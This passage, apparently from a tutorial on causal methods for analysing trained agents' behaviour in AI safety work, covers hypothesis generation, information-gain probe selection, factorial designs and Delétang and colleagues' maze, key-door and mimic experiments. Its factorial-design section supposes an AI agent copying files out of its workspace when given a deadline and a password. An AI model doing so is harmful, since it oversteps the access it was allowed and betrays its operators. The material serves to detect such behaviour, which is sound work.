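
The figure of 0.996 appears so often because the researchers estimated their probabilities from a flat prior, which for two outcomes has the same effect as adding one imaginary run of each. An agent that succeeds in all of n runs therefore gets an estimate of (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 0.996 when n is about 250. So the agent with memory probably never failed after a push, and the other agent probably never succeeded after a push in the sand condition.

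The 0.107 is harder to explain. An agent without memory can respond only to what it sees now, so after a push to the right-hand wall it should behave like an agent that walked there by itself. Agents that walked there went on to the right-hand end in about 98% of runs, but the pushed agent did so in only about 89%. The push may have put it on a tile that it seldom reaches on its own, where it had less practice during training. If so, the intervention changed slightly more than the variable P, although not enough to affect the main conclusion.

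The push shows what an agent relies on, which may be less than it is capable of. An agent with a memory layer could also fail after a push if training had taught it to follow the wall. The success of the agent with memory shows that it remembered something, but that could be either the cue or which wall it had been following. To find out, the analyst could force the agent to walk along the wrong wall from the start. It would still reach the reward if it remembered the cue, but not if it remembered only the wall.

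### How people come up with hypotheses

The analyst had to think of the wall as a possible explanation before testing it. Klahr and Dunbar (1988), in *Dual Space Search During Scientific Reasoning*, studied how people come up with such explanations by giving them a device with one unexplained key. Dunbar and Klahr (1988), in *Developmental Differences in Scientific Discovery Processes*, describe the same experiments and a later one on children.

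The device was BigTrak, a toy tank with a keypad. Its programs are lists of up to sixteen instructions, such as "forward 5" or "fire 2". Twenty undergraduates, all with some programming experience, first learned to use every key except RPT. The researchers then told them that RPT meant "repeat", that it took a number, and that a program could contain it only once. The students had up to 45 minutes to work out what the key did. They thought aloud, and had to state a hypothesis before using the key for the first time.

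RPT N repeats the last N instructions once. In a program of four instructions followed by RPT 2, the third and fourth are replayed. None of the students started with this idea. Seventeen of the twenty assumed that N was the number of repetitions, probably because the number after most other keys sets how many times to do something. If so, RPT 2 would replay the last instruction twice, or the whole program twice. To find the correct rule, the students had to stop thinking of N as a count and see that it determines which part of the program to repeat.

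Nineteen of the twenty students succeeded, after about 20 minutes and 15 experiments on average. Dunbar and Klahr divide the students into Experimenters and Theorists. The thirteen Experimenters gave up on their counting hypotheses and tried different program lengths and values of N, without stating any hypothesis, until a result suggested the rule. The seven Theorists thought of a selecting role for N by searching their memory, before seeing an experiment that pointed directly to it. Theorists averaged 11.4 minutes and 9.3 experiments, compared with 24.5 minutes and 18.4 experiments for Experimenters.

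Those averages don't show that an Experimenter would have done better by theorising. The researchers classified the students by how they reached the solution, and some Experimenters may have started varying the programs because they couldn't think of a better hypothesis. A second study fits that reading. Before ten other students tried the key, the researchers asked them to list possible rules, including ones that other participants might have proposed and ones that BigTrak's designers might have considered. The students listed 4.2 hypotheses on average, and five of the ten named the correct rule. Dunbar and Klahr found that the other five reached it only after running informative experiments, as the Experimenters had done.

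All ten students in the second study succeeded. Once they had started experimenting, they averaged 6.2 minutes and 5.7 experiments, less than half of what the first group needed. The groups were small and took part in separate studies, so the comparison is only suggestive, but making a list before probing takes little effort. An analyst can easily adapt the two prompts to trained agents by asking what a colleague would propose and what rules the training environment would have rewarded besides the intended one.

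### Prior knowledge and the blicket detector

People's expectations can also change what they conclude from the same evidence. Griffiths, Sobel and colleagues (2011) studied this in *Bayes and blickets* with a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up and plays music when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. They also describe an earlier experiment by Sobel and others with four-year-olds.

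In the earlier experiment, the children first saw twelve identical-looking objects tried on the machine. For some children two of the twelve activated it, and for others ten did. Every child then saw the same three trials with two new objects, A and B, from the same box. A and B together activated the machine twice, and then A activated it alone. Nearly all the children in both groups called A a blicket, but they were likely to call B one only if they had learned that blickets were common.

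Bayes' rule gives the same pattern. Suppose each object is a blicket with probability p, independently of the others, and the machine responds exactly when at least one blicket is on it. When A and B activate the machine together, the only possibility ruled out is that neither is a blicket, and the probability for B becomes

P(B is a blicket | A and B activate the machine) = p / (1 − (1 − p)²) = 1 / (2 − p)

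With p = 2/12 this is about 0.55, and with p = 10/12 it is about 0.86. The trial with A alone then proves that A is a blicket. That fully explains the earlier activations, so the probability that B is a blicket returns to p, which is 0.17 in one group and 0.83 in the other. Griffiths and colleagues report that adults' judgements in similar experiments closely matched their Bayesian model's predictions.

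Expectations about how a cause works also affect how much evidence an analyst needs. Griffiths and colleagues compare flipping a light switch with taking a drug for a headache. If a light comes on when someone flips a switch, one trial is nearly enough to show that the switch controls it, because switches work almost every time and lights rarely come on by themselves. A headache that fades after a pill is much weaker evidence that the pill worked, because drugs often fail and headaches often fade anyway. An analyst who assumes that an agent follows its rule without exception will draw strong conclusions from a few runs, and these may be wrong if the agent's behaviour is noisy.

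Strong expectations can also keep people from finding the true explanation. *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* describes an experiment with a machine that might respond to individual blocks or only to combinations of blocks. Children and adults both initially thought combinations less likely. When demonstrations favoured the "individual" principle, both groups were equally good at applying it to new blocks. But when the evidence favoured combinations, the children put the right combinations on the machine and the adults did not.

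### Generating hypotheses from a theory

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Theory-Based Causal Induction*, argue that the list of hypotheses comes from prior theory. They begin with Edmond Halley, who noticed in 1695 that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 had followed very similar paths about 76 years apart. Newton's physics supplied two kinds of explanation, three comets on open curves or one comet on a closed ellipse, and the data helped Halley choose between them. He judged the single comet far more probable and predicted its return in 1758.

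In their framework, a causal theory has three parts:

- An ontology, which lists the kinds of things in the domain and the properties they can have.
- Plausible relations, which say which kinds of things can influence which others.
- Functional form, which says how causes produce their effects, for example whether they always work and how several causes combine.

Their main example is an experiment in which researchers inject mice with chemicals and see which genes become active. The theory allows chemicals to influence genes but rules out all other causal relations. With two chemicals and two genes, there are four possible arrows, each present or absent, so the theory allows 2⁴ = 16 graphs. Without the theory, the same four variables would allow 543 graphs. If each arrow exists with probability p, independently of the others, a graph with k arrows has a prior probability of pᵏ(1 − p)⁴⁻ᵏ,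 so the theory supplies both the hypotheses and their priors.

For the functional form, Griffiths and Tenenbaum use a rule called noisy-OR, in which each cause has its own independent chance of producing the effect. If a gene becomes active with probability w₀ when no chemical is present, and a chemical succeeds in activating it with probability w₁, then after an injection

P(gene active) = 1 − (1 − w₀)(1 − w₁)

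With w₀ = 0.1 and w₁ = 0.5, this is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

An analyst can write a similar theory for agents in mazes. Its ontology would contain floors, walls, rewards, positions and actions. Its plausible relations might let a feature influence an action only if the agent can see the feature at that moment, or if the agent saw it earlier and something has stored the information since. The store could be the agent's memory or its surroundings, so an analyst who writes the assumption this way has a good chance of thinking of the wall in the floor-memory maze.

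The functional form of a hypothesis, meaning the rule for how features combine, is easy to overlook. Suppose an agent turns left only when the floor is grass and a lamp is lit. An analyst who switches the lamp on and off while the floor is sand will see no effect. If every hypothesis lets each feature act on its own, the analyst will wrongly conclude that the lamp doesn't matter. To avoid this problem, a model in *Actively Learning to Learn Causal Relationships* pairs the set of blocks that are blickets with the form of the rule by which they activate the machine. With six blocks there are 2⁶ = 64 possible sets, and each can go with every form. An analyst can likewise pair each set of relevant features with a rule for how they combine.

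Griffiths and Tenenbaum proposed their framework to explain how people learn, and they point out that it does not guarantee correct beliefs. Someone who reasons perfectly from the wrong theory can reach false conclusions even after extensive experience. Analysts of trained agents run this risk because much of their intuition about behaviour comes from people and animals. It is usually safer to give an implausible relation a low prior than to exclude it from the theory, since no amount of data can raise a prior of zero.

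### When the true hypothesis is missing

Suppose again that the agent in the grass-sand maze turns at random, but the analyst compares only the floor and reward hypotheses, with equal priors and 99% reliability. In twenty probes with the reward opposite the end that the floor indicates, the agent goes to the reward eleven times and to the other end nine times. The odds in favour of the reward hypothesis are then 99¹¹⁻⁹, or 9,801 to 1, so its posterior is about 0.9999. But if that hypothesis were true, the analyst would expect about 0.2 exceptions in twenty probes, not nine, and the probability of nine or more would be less than one in a trillion.

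The analyst has to compare each hypothesis's predictions with the agent's actual responses to find out whether any hypothesis on the list fits the data well. If even the leading hypothesis gives the data a tiny probability, the true hypothesis is probably missing from the list, or one of the auxiliary assumptions is false.

Another safeguard is to add a hypothesis that makes no specific prediction, such as "the agent turns left or right at random". Even if the analyst gives it a prior of only 0.001, the odds after the twenty probes above are about two billion to one in its favour over the reward hypothesis. This catch-all would also do well if the agent were following a feature the analyst had not recorded. Its success is therefore a reason to look for a better explanation, but is not enough to show that the agent behaves randomly.

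If the favourite hypothesis needs one exception after another, that can also be a sign that a hypothesis is missing. Dunbar and Klahr saw this when they gave the BigTrak problem to 22 children aged eight to eleven, who had all had 45 hours of programming lessons. Only two found the rule, but fourteen were certain that they had. The twenty who failed treated N as a counter throughout. When RPT 2 repeated a program once instead of twice, some of them decided that the key repeats it N − 1 times, or N/2 times. Both rules fit that result, but for N = 4 they predict three and two repetitions, and BigTrak never makes more than one. Other children said that the device usually worked the way they thought, or ran another experiment that they expected to fit their hypothesis, which is a form of positive testing.

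Lack of evidence doesn't explain why the children failed, because they ran 17% of their programs in the part of the range that best separates the correct rule from its rivals, the same share as the adults in the first study. But in Klahr and Dunbar's account, the children, unlike the adults, rarely checked a new hypothesis against earlier results. An analyst can guard against this by keeping all the responses and testing each revised hypothesis against all of them, then on new probes that could prove it wrong.

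When no hypothesis fits, the analyst should first rule out problems that are easy to check, such as an error in the scoring code or an object that the agent could not see. If those checks find nothing, the analyst can look for an assumption that all the failed hypotheses share. The Theorists did this with BigTrak. They noticed that the key sometimes repeated one instruction and sometimes the whole program, while every counting hypothesis assumed that it always repeated the same unit. Dropping that assumption eliminated all of those hypotheses at once. An analyst who can't find a shared assumption can go back to exploring, as the Experimenters did, looking first for what the runs that went wrong have in common.

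A single odd result is seldom a good reason to start again. Schunn and Klahr (2000), in *Multiple Space Search in Scientific Discovery*, quote Francis Crick recalling James Watson's view that no good model ever accounted for all the facts, because some of the data would be misleading or wrong. If the agent runs in a simulator, the analyst can usually find out whether an odd result was a fluke by rerunning the situation with many seeds. An exception in one run out of a hundred may be chance, but one that occurs whenever the lamp is lit needs an explanation.

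Sometimes nothing shows that a hypothesis is missing. An analyst of the floor-memory maze who considered only internal memory would have found that this hypothesis fitted the ordinary runs of both agents almost perfectly. Good predictions are reassuring only if the analyst has tried situations where another explanation would have predicted a different result.

### Human concepts and the agent's own

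Analysts write hypotheses in terms such as "floor", "wall" and "reward" because people describe mazes that way, but a neural network may not divide its input the same way. The agent that seems to follow the floor may respond only to a single tile beside the junction. In the grass-sand maze, the floor is always all grass or all sand, so "follows the floor" and "follows that tile" predict the same turn in every run, including those in which the researchers changed the floor. The two hypotheses would predict different turns in a maze where that tile differed from the rest of the floor.

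Delétang and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations do not describe the agent's underlying mechanisms, such as the activity of individual neurons. They consider this an advantage, because people can understand an explanation that leaves out implementation details. They add that the analyst can choose the level of detail, with a general model for the agent's overall behaviour and finer models for particular cases.

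That is a good reply to the complaint that such explanations leave out the neurons. "The floor drives this agent's turn" correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the floor, whatever the network does internally. But "floor" may still be the wrong variable, because an abstract concept can group together situations that the agent treats differently.

Probing can partly settle whether a concept is a good variable for an agent. If "the floor is sand" is a good variable, every way of making the floor sand should have the same effect on the agent's behaviour. To test this, the analyst can change only the tiles near the junction, change only those near the start, or use a different shade of sand. If the agent responds differently to these versions, the analyst should split the variable into smaller ones. Otherwise, the variable is adequate for the versions tried.

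The agent may also depend on a pattern that people have no word for. The analyst could still find it by changing small parts of the observation one at a time, although that takes many probes and can miss parts that matter only in combination. The result might be a rule such as "turns left when these seven cells have these values", which could predict the agent's turns very well but would be much harder to understand than "follows the floor".

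## Choosing the probes

Before running a probe, the analyst can work out what response each hypothesis predicts. The probe can help the analyst choose between hypotheses only if their predictions differ. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* expresses this in terms of likelihoods, recommending manipulations that make the response more probable under one hypothesis than under another.

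Suppose an AI agent is instructed to delete a file (A), writes a plan that may mention the deletion (B), and then may delete the file (C). In ordinary runs, the instruction, the mention and the deletion occur together. One hypothesis is a chain, A → B → C, in which the instruction shapes the plan and the plan guides the action. The other is a common cause, B ← A → C, in which the instruction produces both the plan and the action, and the plan has no influence on the action. Correcting the agent's plans would help control its actions only if the chain hypothesis is right.

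Assume for now that every cause always works and that nothing happens without a cause.

| Probe | Chain predicts | Common cause predicts | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the instruction | plan mentions deletion, file deleted | plan mentions deletion, file deleted | 0 bits |
| Write the deletion into the plan, without the instruction | file deleted | file kept | 1 bit |
| Force the deletion, without the instruction | plan doesn't mention it | plan doesn't mention it | 0 bits |

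The analyst could also give the instruction and then remove the deletion from the plan. The chain predicts that the agent will keep the file, and the common cause predicts that the agent will delete it, so this probe also provides 1 bit.

### Expected information gain

The last column of the table is the average reduction in uncertainty about the hypotheses that a probe is expected to bring. For a probe a, with possible responses y and hypotheses g, it is

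EIG(a) = H(G) − Σ P(y | a) · H(G | a, y)

where the sum runs over the responses. H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H(G) = Σ P(g) · log₂(1 / P(g))

Two equally probable hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit, and a single certain hypothesis has an entropy of 0. Giving the instruction produces the same response under both hypotheses, so they stay equally probable and the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. Writing the deletion into the plan can produce two responses, each with probability 0.5. Either one leaves only one hypothesis, so the gain is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

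Real agents are less reliable. If each cause works only 80% of the time, writing the deletion into the plan is worth 0.61 bits. A deletion would still prove the chain, but a kept file may only mean the plan didn't have its usual effect. Giving the instruction is now worth 0.12 bits instead of nothing, because the agent will occasionally leave the deletion out of its plan, and if it still deletes the file, the plan cannot have been the cause.

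The same quantity can be written another way:

EIG(a) = H(Y | a) − Σ P(g) · H(Y | g, a)

A probe's expected information gain is the analyst's uncertainty about the response, minus the average uncertainty that would remain if the analyst knew which hypothesis was true. So an unpredictable response need not be informative. If the agent would toss a coin under every hypothesis, the analyst can't guess the response but learns nothing from seeing it.

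Expected information gain covers only the hypotheses on the list, so a probe's score doesn't reflect its chance of revealing something that none of them predicted. Giving the instruction scores zero in the deterministic example, but if the agent ignored the instruction, both hypotheses would be false. It is therefore sensible to use a few probes on situations chosen only because they are unfamiliar. The measure also weights all uncertainty equally. If two hypotheses would lead to the same decision about deployment, the analyst gains little by separating them, however many bits the probe yields.

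### How people choose interventions

Steyvers, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2003), in *Inferring causal networks from observations and interventions*, studied how people learn causal structure from random samples of a system's own behaviour and from samples in which someone has set one or more of the variables. Later researchers cite their results as evidence that people find it hard to learn structure from observation alone. A version of expected information gain fitted their participants' choices of intervention well. However, Coenen, Rehder and Gureckis (2014), in *Decisions to intervene on causal systems are adaptively selected*, point out that the best-fitting version assumed that people considered only a favourite structure and the simpler structures contained in it, which are far fewer than all the possible structures.

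Coenen, Rehder and Gureckis removed this complication by showing people exactly two hypotheses. They recruited 105 people online and gave each 27 problems. Each problem showed a "computer chip" with three components and two possible wiring diagrams. Participants switched on one component at a time, saw which others came on, and chose a diagram when they were ready. Each link worked 80% of the time, and no component came on by itself. Participants could earn a bonus of up to a dollar for a correct answer, minus ten cents for every intervention.

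The researchers compared expected information gain with positive testing, the habit of choosing probes that should produce the effect if a favoured hypothesis is true, whether or not those probes distinguish it from its rivals. They scored each component by the largest share of links, in either diagram, that switching it on could activate. In the instruction and plan example, the instruction would score 1 because it activates every link in both diagrams, while the plan would score 0.5 and the action 0. Positive testing therefore recommends giving the instruction, even though its expected information gain is zero in the deterministic case.

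A weighted mixture of the two strategies fitted the choices of the 105 participants, but neither strategy did alone. Many individuals fell somewhere between the two strategies. Participants chose the right diagram 87% of the time, after an average of 1.56 interventions, and those who gave more weight to information gain were more accurate (a correlation of 0.44).

In these problems, an ideal learner who chose one intervention by positive testing would have reached 85% accuracy, only slightly below the 92% for information gain. In a second experiment, with 122 people, the researchers varied the size of this gap. One group began with 20 problems where a single positive test would give an ideal learner only 62% accuracy, compared with 91% for information gain. For the other group's problems, the figures were 93% and 95%. Both groups then worked on the 20 problems from the first experiment, and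 the group that had started with the larger gap relied more on information gain.

Coenen, Rehder and Gureckis (2015) found in the third experiment of *Strategies to intervene on causal systems are adaptively selected* that time pressure pushed people back towards positive testing. They conclude that people trade off expected performance against mental effort. Positive testing is easier because people can think through one hypothesis at a time, while choosing by information gain requires comparing the predictions of several hypotheses.

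An analyst can do most of that comparison before any runs by filling in a table like the one for the instruction and the plan, which shows every probe whose predictions are the same in all columns. Given the effect of time pressure, it is better to fill in the table well before the results are due. It also helps to record afterwards how well each probe separated the hypotheses. Nussenbaum, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Information-Seeking Strategies Change Across Childhood and Adolescence*, found that people's choice of interventions keeps improving into adolescence, and suggest that the improvement may come from noticing how well earlier interventions separated hypotheses.

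Positive testing is reasonable when each hypothesis predicts the effect in only a few situations and those situations differ between hypotheses. Suppose exactly one of twenty objects makes an agent stop. The analyst gives the lamp a probability of 0.5 and divides the rest equally among the other nineteen objects. Testing the lamp alone is a positive test, because the analyst's leading hypothesis predicts that the agent will stop, and it yields 1 bit of information. Testing any other object alone yields only 0.18 bits on average, because the agent will almost certainly walk on.

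The strategy fails when the favoured hypothesis is too narrow. If an analyst believes that an agent stops for red lamps, and it actually stops for lamps of any colour, every test with a red lamp will seem to confirm the hypothesis. To discover the mistake, the analyst has to try a blue lamp, for which the hypothesis predicts no response. This may be the more important mistake for a safety analyst to avoid, since no number of positive tests will show that an agent misbehaves in more situations than the hypothesis covers.

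### Changing one feature or several

Science teachers usually tell students to change one variable at a time, so that if the behaviour changes, that variable is the only candidate cause. But this rule can waste many probes. *Testing one or multiple* (Coenen, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2019) shows that the rule's efficiency depends on causal sparsity, meaning how small a share of the candidate features affects the outcome.

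If each of the twenty objects is now equally likely to be the one that makes the agent stop, an analyst who tests them one at a time needs 10.45 probes on average to find it, compared with 4.4 for an analyst who puts half of the remaining candidates in the room each time and sees whether the agent stops.

Halving is no longer the best method when more of the features are effective. The table gives the expected information gain of the first probe with six features, when any one effective feature is enough to produce the behaviour and the analyst knows how many are effective but not which.

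| Effective features, out of six | Turn on one | Turn on two | Turn on three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 bits | 0.92 bits | 1.00 bits |
| 2 | 0.92 bits | 0.97 bits | 0.72 bits |
| 3 | 1.00 bits | 0.72 bits | 0.29 bits |
| 5 | 0.65 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

In every row, the best probe is the one whose chance of producing the behaviour is closest to 50%. When five of the six features are effective, turning on any two always produces the behaviour, so the analyst learns nothing from doing so.

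Coenen, Ruggeri and colleagues built a box with six switches and a wheel, and told 15 people that one switch worked and another 15 that five did. Each test cost a fifty-cent token from the participant's potential bonus. Of those who expected five working switches, 14 tested the switches one at a time, compared with 4 of those who expected one. Most people adapted, but across four experiments the researchers found a bias towards testing one variable at a time, even when testing several together was more efficient. When one of six switches works, testing half the remaining switches at once saves two thirds of a test on average, which may have been too little for some people to notice.

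About a third of participants also ran at least one more test after their earlier results had settled the answer. An analyst can avoid this by crossing off refuted hypotheses after each probe, but can rarely rule one out completely if the agent's responses are noisy.

Before choosing between single changes and halving, the analyst should estimate how many candidate features are likely to matter. It helps to start by testing one condition with all the features and one with none, as the researchers did when they demonstrated the box. If the behaviour is the same in both, there may be no relevant feature to find.

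Halving also depends on features not interfering with each other. If one object makes the agent stop and another makes it ignore all objects, putting both in the room hides the effect of the first. If the agent stops only when two objects are present together, halving may put one in each half, and neither half will make it stop.

### Factorial designs

Changing one feature at a time can miss the effect of a combination. An agent might copy files out of its workspace in 80% of runs when it has both a tight deadline and access to a password, and never otherwise. An analyst who starts with neither and adds each one separately will see no copying. If the analyst instead starts with both and removes either one, the copying will stop.

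A full factorial design tests every combination of the features, here four conditions. It reveals interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. The password raises the rate of copying by 0.8 when there is a deadline and by 0 when there isn't. The password's main effect is the average of the two, 0.4, which is not its effect in either situation.

When features don't interact, a factorial design also makes better use of the runs. With three features and 80 runs, changing one feature at a time gives four conditions (the baseline and three changes) of 20 runs each, so each effect is estimated by comparing 20 runs with 20 others. A full factorial has eight conditions of 10 runs each. Each feature is present in half of the conditions, so each main effect is estimated by comparing 40 runs with 40 others.

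The drawback is that the number of conditions doubles with each added feature, so ten features that can be on or off give 1,024 combinations. The analyst can instead change one feature at a time from two baselines, one with everything off and one with everything on, which takes 22 conditions for ten features. This would detect the agent that needs both a deadline and a password, because removing either from the full set stops the copying. If a feature has different effects from the two baselines, the analyst can then run a small factorial design on that feature and those likely to interact with it. The analyst will still miss some interactions, such as a behaviour that occurs only when two particular features are present and two others are absent.

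### Intervening in the middle of a run

Some variables don't exist at the start of a run. An analyst can't replace an agent's plan until the agent has written it, and in the floor-memory maze, the agent had to see its cue before the researchers could push the agent to the opposite wall. To change such a variable, the analyst lets the run proceed normally up to a chosen moment, intervenes, and lets the agent continue.

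The timing of a probe helps to locate a cause. If changing the floor before the junction redirects an agent, but making the same change one step later has no effect, the agent has settled on its turn by the later step. In a simulator, the analyst can try the change at successive steps of the same run.

A mid-run intervention can put the agent in a situation it would never have reached by itself. Delétang and colleagues note that the analyst then has to estimate what happens next from new runs that start at the altered moment, since the ordinary runs contain no examples. The agent may also react to the strangeness of the situation. To control for this, the analyst can make an equally abrupt change that is unimportant under every hypothesis, such as rewording the plan without changing its content. If that changes the action as much as removing the deletion from the plan does, the plan's content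 may not be what matters.

### How many experiments identify a causal graph

An experimenter could test whether one variable directly causes another by varying the first while holding all the others fixed, then repeating this for every combination of fixed values and every pair of variables. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2004), in *N − 1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables*, calculate that this could take 295,245 experiments for ten genes with three levels of activity each. They prove that N − 1 experiments are enough to identify the whole graph of N variables, for N greater than two, when each experiment randomises at most one variable, so nine are enough for the ten genes.

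Their method randomises N − 1 of the variables in turn and records all of them each time. Randomising a variable X removes the arrows that point into X but leaves the arrows among the other variables intact, so the data still show which of those are directly connected. If a variable directly connected to X varies with the randomised X, the arrow runs from X to that variable. If not, it runs the other way. The experimenter doesn't need to randomise the last variable, because randomising the others has already tested all its connections.

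No method that randomises one variable at a time can guarantee success with fewer experiments. If the experimenter leaves two variables unrandomised, and both cause all the others, the data may show that the two are connected without showing which causes the other. Choosing each experiment based on earlier results doesn't improve this worst case, although it may well reduce the number of experiments needed in a typical case.

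Randomising several variables at once, independently of each other, reduces the number of experiments needed. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2005), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, put it at about log₂ N + 1 for N variables. For example, sixteen variables can each have a different code of four binary digits. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, the second every variable whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two codes differ in at least one digit, so for every pair there is an experiment that randomises one variable and leaves the other alone, which settles the direction of any arrow between them. These four experiments, plus one round of passive observation to find out which pairs are connected, make five, whereas randomising one variable at a time could take fifteen.

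These results depend on strong assumptions:

- No variable causes itself through a loop.
- The experimenter has recorded every common cause of the variables.
- The causal Markov condition holds.
- Variables are independent only where the structure of the graph makes them so, and never because two effects happen to cancel (faithfulness).
- The experimenter can intervene on every variable.
- The data are perfect, so each "experiment" stands for an unlimited number of runs.

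For an agent, the assumption about loops is the easiest to satisfy. Its action changes what it sees, and what it sees changes its next action, but the loop disappears if the analyst treats each step as a separate variable, though this makes the graph much larger. Unrecorded common causes are harder to handle. *N − 1 Experiments Suffice* reports that they generally require more experiments but gives no bound on the number. *Design of Experiment for Discovering Directed Mixed Graph* (2025) addresses graphs that can include both loops and hidden common causes. In such graphs, two variables with no direct connection can remain dependent whatever else the analyst takes into account, which makes the structure even harder to recover from observation.

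The numbers are of limited use to someone studying an agent, who often knows the order of events and is interested in one behaviour rather than the whole graph. But the binary codes suggest a check on any plan. For each pair of variables whose relation is in doubt, at least one experiment should change one of them and leave the other alone.

### The key-door experiment

Delétang and colleagues used the grass-sand maze to test whether one variable affects another, and the key-door environment to test which pathway the effect takes. In the key-door environment, a room contains a key and a door, and the reward lies behind the door. The program randomly chooses where the agent starts, where the key is, and whether the door is open or closed. The agent needs the key to get through a closed door. Agent A trained with both open and closed doors, and agent B only with closed ones. Both reach the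 reward in nearly every ordinary run, A with probability 0.977 and B with 0.991.

The model has three variables: the state of the door (D), whether the agent picks up the key (K), and whether it gets the reward (R). The researchers wanted to know whether the pathway D → K → R exists, that is, whether the agent uses the state of the door to decide whether to pick up the key, and so gets the reward.

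| Probability | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, in ordinary runs with the key | 0.974 | 0.993 |
| Reward, in ordinary runs without the key | 0.989 | 0.445 |
| Reward, under do(K = yes) | 0.979 | 0.993 |
| Reward, under do(K = no) | 0.497 | 0.334 |
| Key, under do(D = closed) | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Key, under do(D = open) | 0.513 | 0.996 |

When the researchers controlled whether A had the key, A's chance of reaching the reward was 0.979 with the key and 0.497 without it. Ordinary runs don't show this difference because A leaves the key behind almost only when the door is open and it doesn't need one. B leaves the key behind so rarely that the 0.445 figure for B must come from a handful of ordinary runs at most.

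To measure the pathway, Delétang and colleagues chain its two links together:

f(d) = Σ P(R = 1 | do(K = k)) · P(K = k | do(D = d))

The sum covers having the key and not having it. The path effect is f(closed) − f(open). Since K has only two values, this equals the effect of the key on the reward multiplied by the effect of the door on the key:

Agent A: (0.979 − 0.497) × (0.998 − 0.513) = 0.482 × 0.485 ≈ 0.234

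Agent B: (0.993 − 0.334) × (0.998 − 0.996) = 0.659 × 0.002 ≈ 0.001

Delétang and colleagues correctly conclude that A uses the pathway and B does not. But 0.234 describes A's behavior poorly, because the key matters only if the door is closed, and the probabilities under do(K = yes) and do(K = no) pool runs with open and closed doors.

The other published figures let us estimate the separate effects. A reaches the reward with probability 0.995 when the door is open and 0.960 when it is closed, almost always with the key in the closed case. The estimate assumes that the door is open in half the runs, that an agent without the key never gets through a closed door, and that the key makes no difference when the door is open.

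| Door | With the key | Without the key | Effect of the key | Path effect (× 0.485) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0 | 0 |
| Closed | 0.960 | 0 | 0.960 | 0.47 |
| Average | 0.978 | 0.498 | 0.480 | 0.23 |

The averages agree with the reported 0.979, 0.497 and 0.234 to within about 0.001, which supports the assumptions. So A's path effect is near zero when the door is open and about 0.47 when it is closed, and the published number is the midpoint of the two. An analyst who wants the separate effects should keep the actual door fixed at some state d* in the reward term:

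f(d, d*) = Σ P(R = 1 | do(K = k), do(D = d*)) · P(K = k | do(D = d))

Let d be the state of the door that determines the agent's decision about the key, and d* the state that determines whether the agent can get through. The probes need a factorial design that covers all four combinations of door and key.

B's 0.334 may contain another interaction. If a closed door always stops B when it has no key, B must be reaching the reward in only about two thirds of the runs where it has no key and the door is open. B never saw an open door in training, so it may not have learned to go straight to the reward. A's 0.513 also needs explaining, because an agent that fetched the key only when it needed one would score close to 0. The key might lie on A's way to the door in only some rooms, which the analyst could check by splitting the runs by the key's position.

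The experiment also shows why faithfulness is a risky assumption for competent agents. If A treated the key as it does when the door is open, closing the door would lower its success from 0.995 to about 0.49. But A fetches the key more often when the door is closed, which brings success back up to 0.960. These two strong effects nearly cancel, so ordinary runs show almost no relation between door and reward. If an agent compensated perfectly, the runs would show no relation, and a search method that assumes faithfulness would leave out the arrows.

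A mid-run intervention could test the estimate of 0.47. The analyst starts a run with the door open, lets A decide about the key, and closes the door just before A gets there. If A has left the key behind, the analyst also removes it from the room so A can't go back for it. A should reach the reward in about 49% of these runs, compared with 96% when the door is closed from the beginning.

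## Turning responses into degrees of belief

After a probe, the analyst must decide how far the response should shift belief among the rival hypotheses. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Delétang et al.) works through one such calculation for its *mimic* environment, a corridor in which either the blue or the red agent leads and the other copies it.

### The mimic experiment

The imitator picks its step at random 10% of the time. A random pick still agrees with the leader half the time, so the two should agree with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

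The researchers first ran the pair 1,000 times without interfering, to estimate how often each combination of steps occurred, and gave each hypothesis a prior of 0.5. Such runs leave the posterior at 0.5 because the joint distribution of the two steps, B and R, factors equally well in either order.

The analyst then forces red to step left and watches blue. If blue is the leader, it ignores red and goes left half the time. If red is the leader, blue copies the forced step 95% of the time.

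| Blue's response to do(R = left) | Probability if blue leads | Probability if red leads | Posterior that blue leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.95) ≈ 0.345 |
| right | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 0.909 |

A match is only mild evidence that red leads, because blue would match by luck half the time even if it were leading. An imitator rarely mismatches, so a mismatch is much stronger evidence that blue leads.

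### Why the forced variable drops out of the likelihood

The analyst's push breaks the tie because it replaces whatever normally determines red's step. That is red's habit of copying, P(R | B), if blue leads, or red's random choice, P(R), if red leads. Neither affected the forced run, so the likelihood should exclude both. It is therefore P(B = left) if blue leads and P(B = left | R = left) if red leads. An analyst who mistakenly kept red's factor would get 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 under both hypotheses and conclude that the push provided no evidence for either.

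The same procedure works for larger models. The analyst writes the likelihood as a product with one factor per variable, drops the factor for each variable they set, and puts the forced value into the remaining factors wherever that variable acts as a cause. For the chain from instruction (A) to plan (B) to action (C), the ordinary likelihood is P(A) · P(B | A) · P(C | B). If the analyst writes the plan by hand, they drop P(B | A), which leaves P(A) · P(C | B). Selecting logged runs in which the plan mentions the deletion does not remove P(B | A), because the agent wrote those plans itself.

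Delétang and colleagues print posteriors for "blue leads" of 0.361 after a match and 0.823 after a mismatch, but the noise they describe would give 0.345 and 0.909. The printed values imply that the imitator fails to match in nearly 11% of runs, more than twice the 5% implied by the description. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since an estimate from about 500 runs (those in which red went left) would usually land within a percentage point or two of the true rate. The figures would make sense if the imitator's "random" steps always went against the leader, which would give a mismatch rate of 10%. Either way, a match favours red as the leader and a mismatch favours blue, but the printed values make a mismatch weaker evidence for blue than it would be with the noise as described.

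### Repeating the probe

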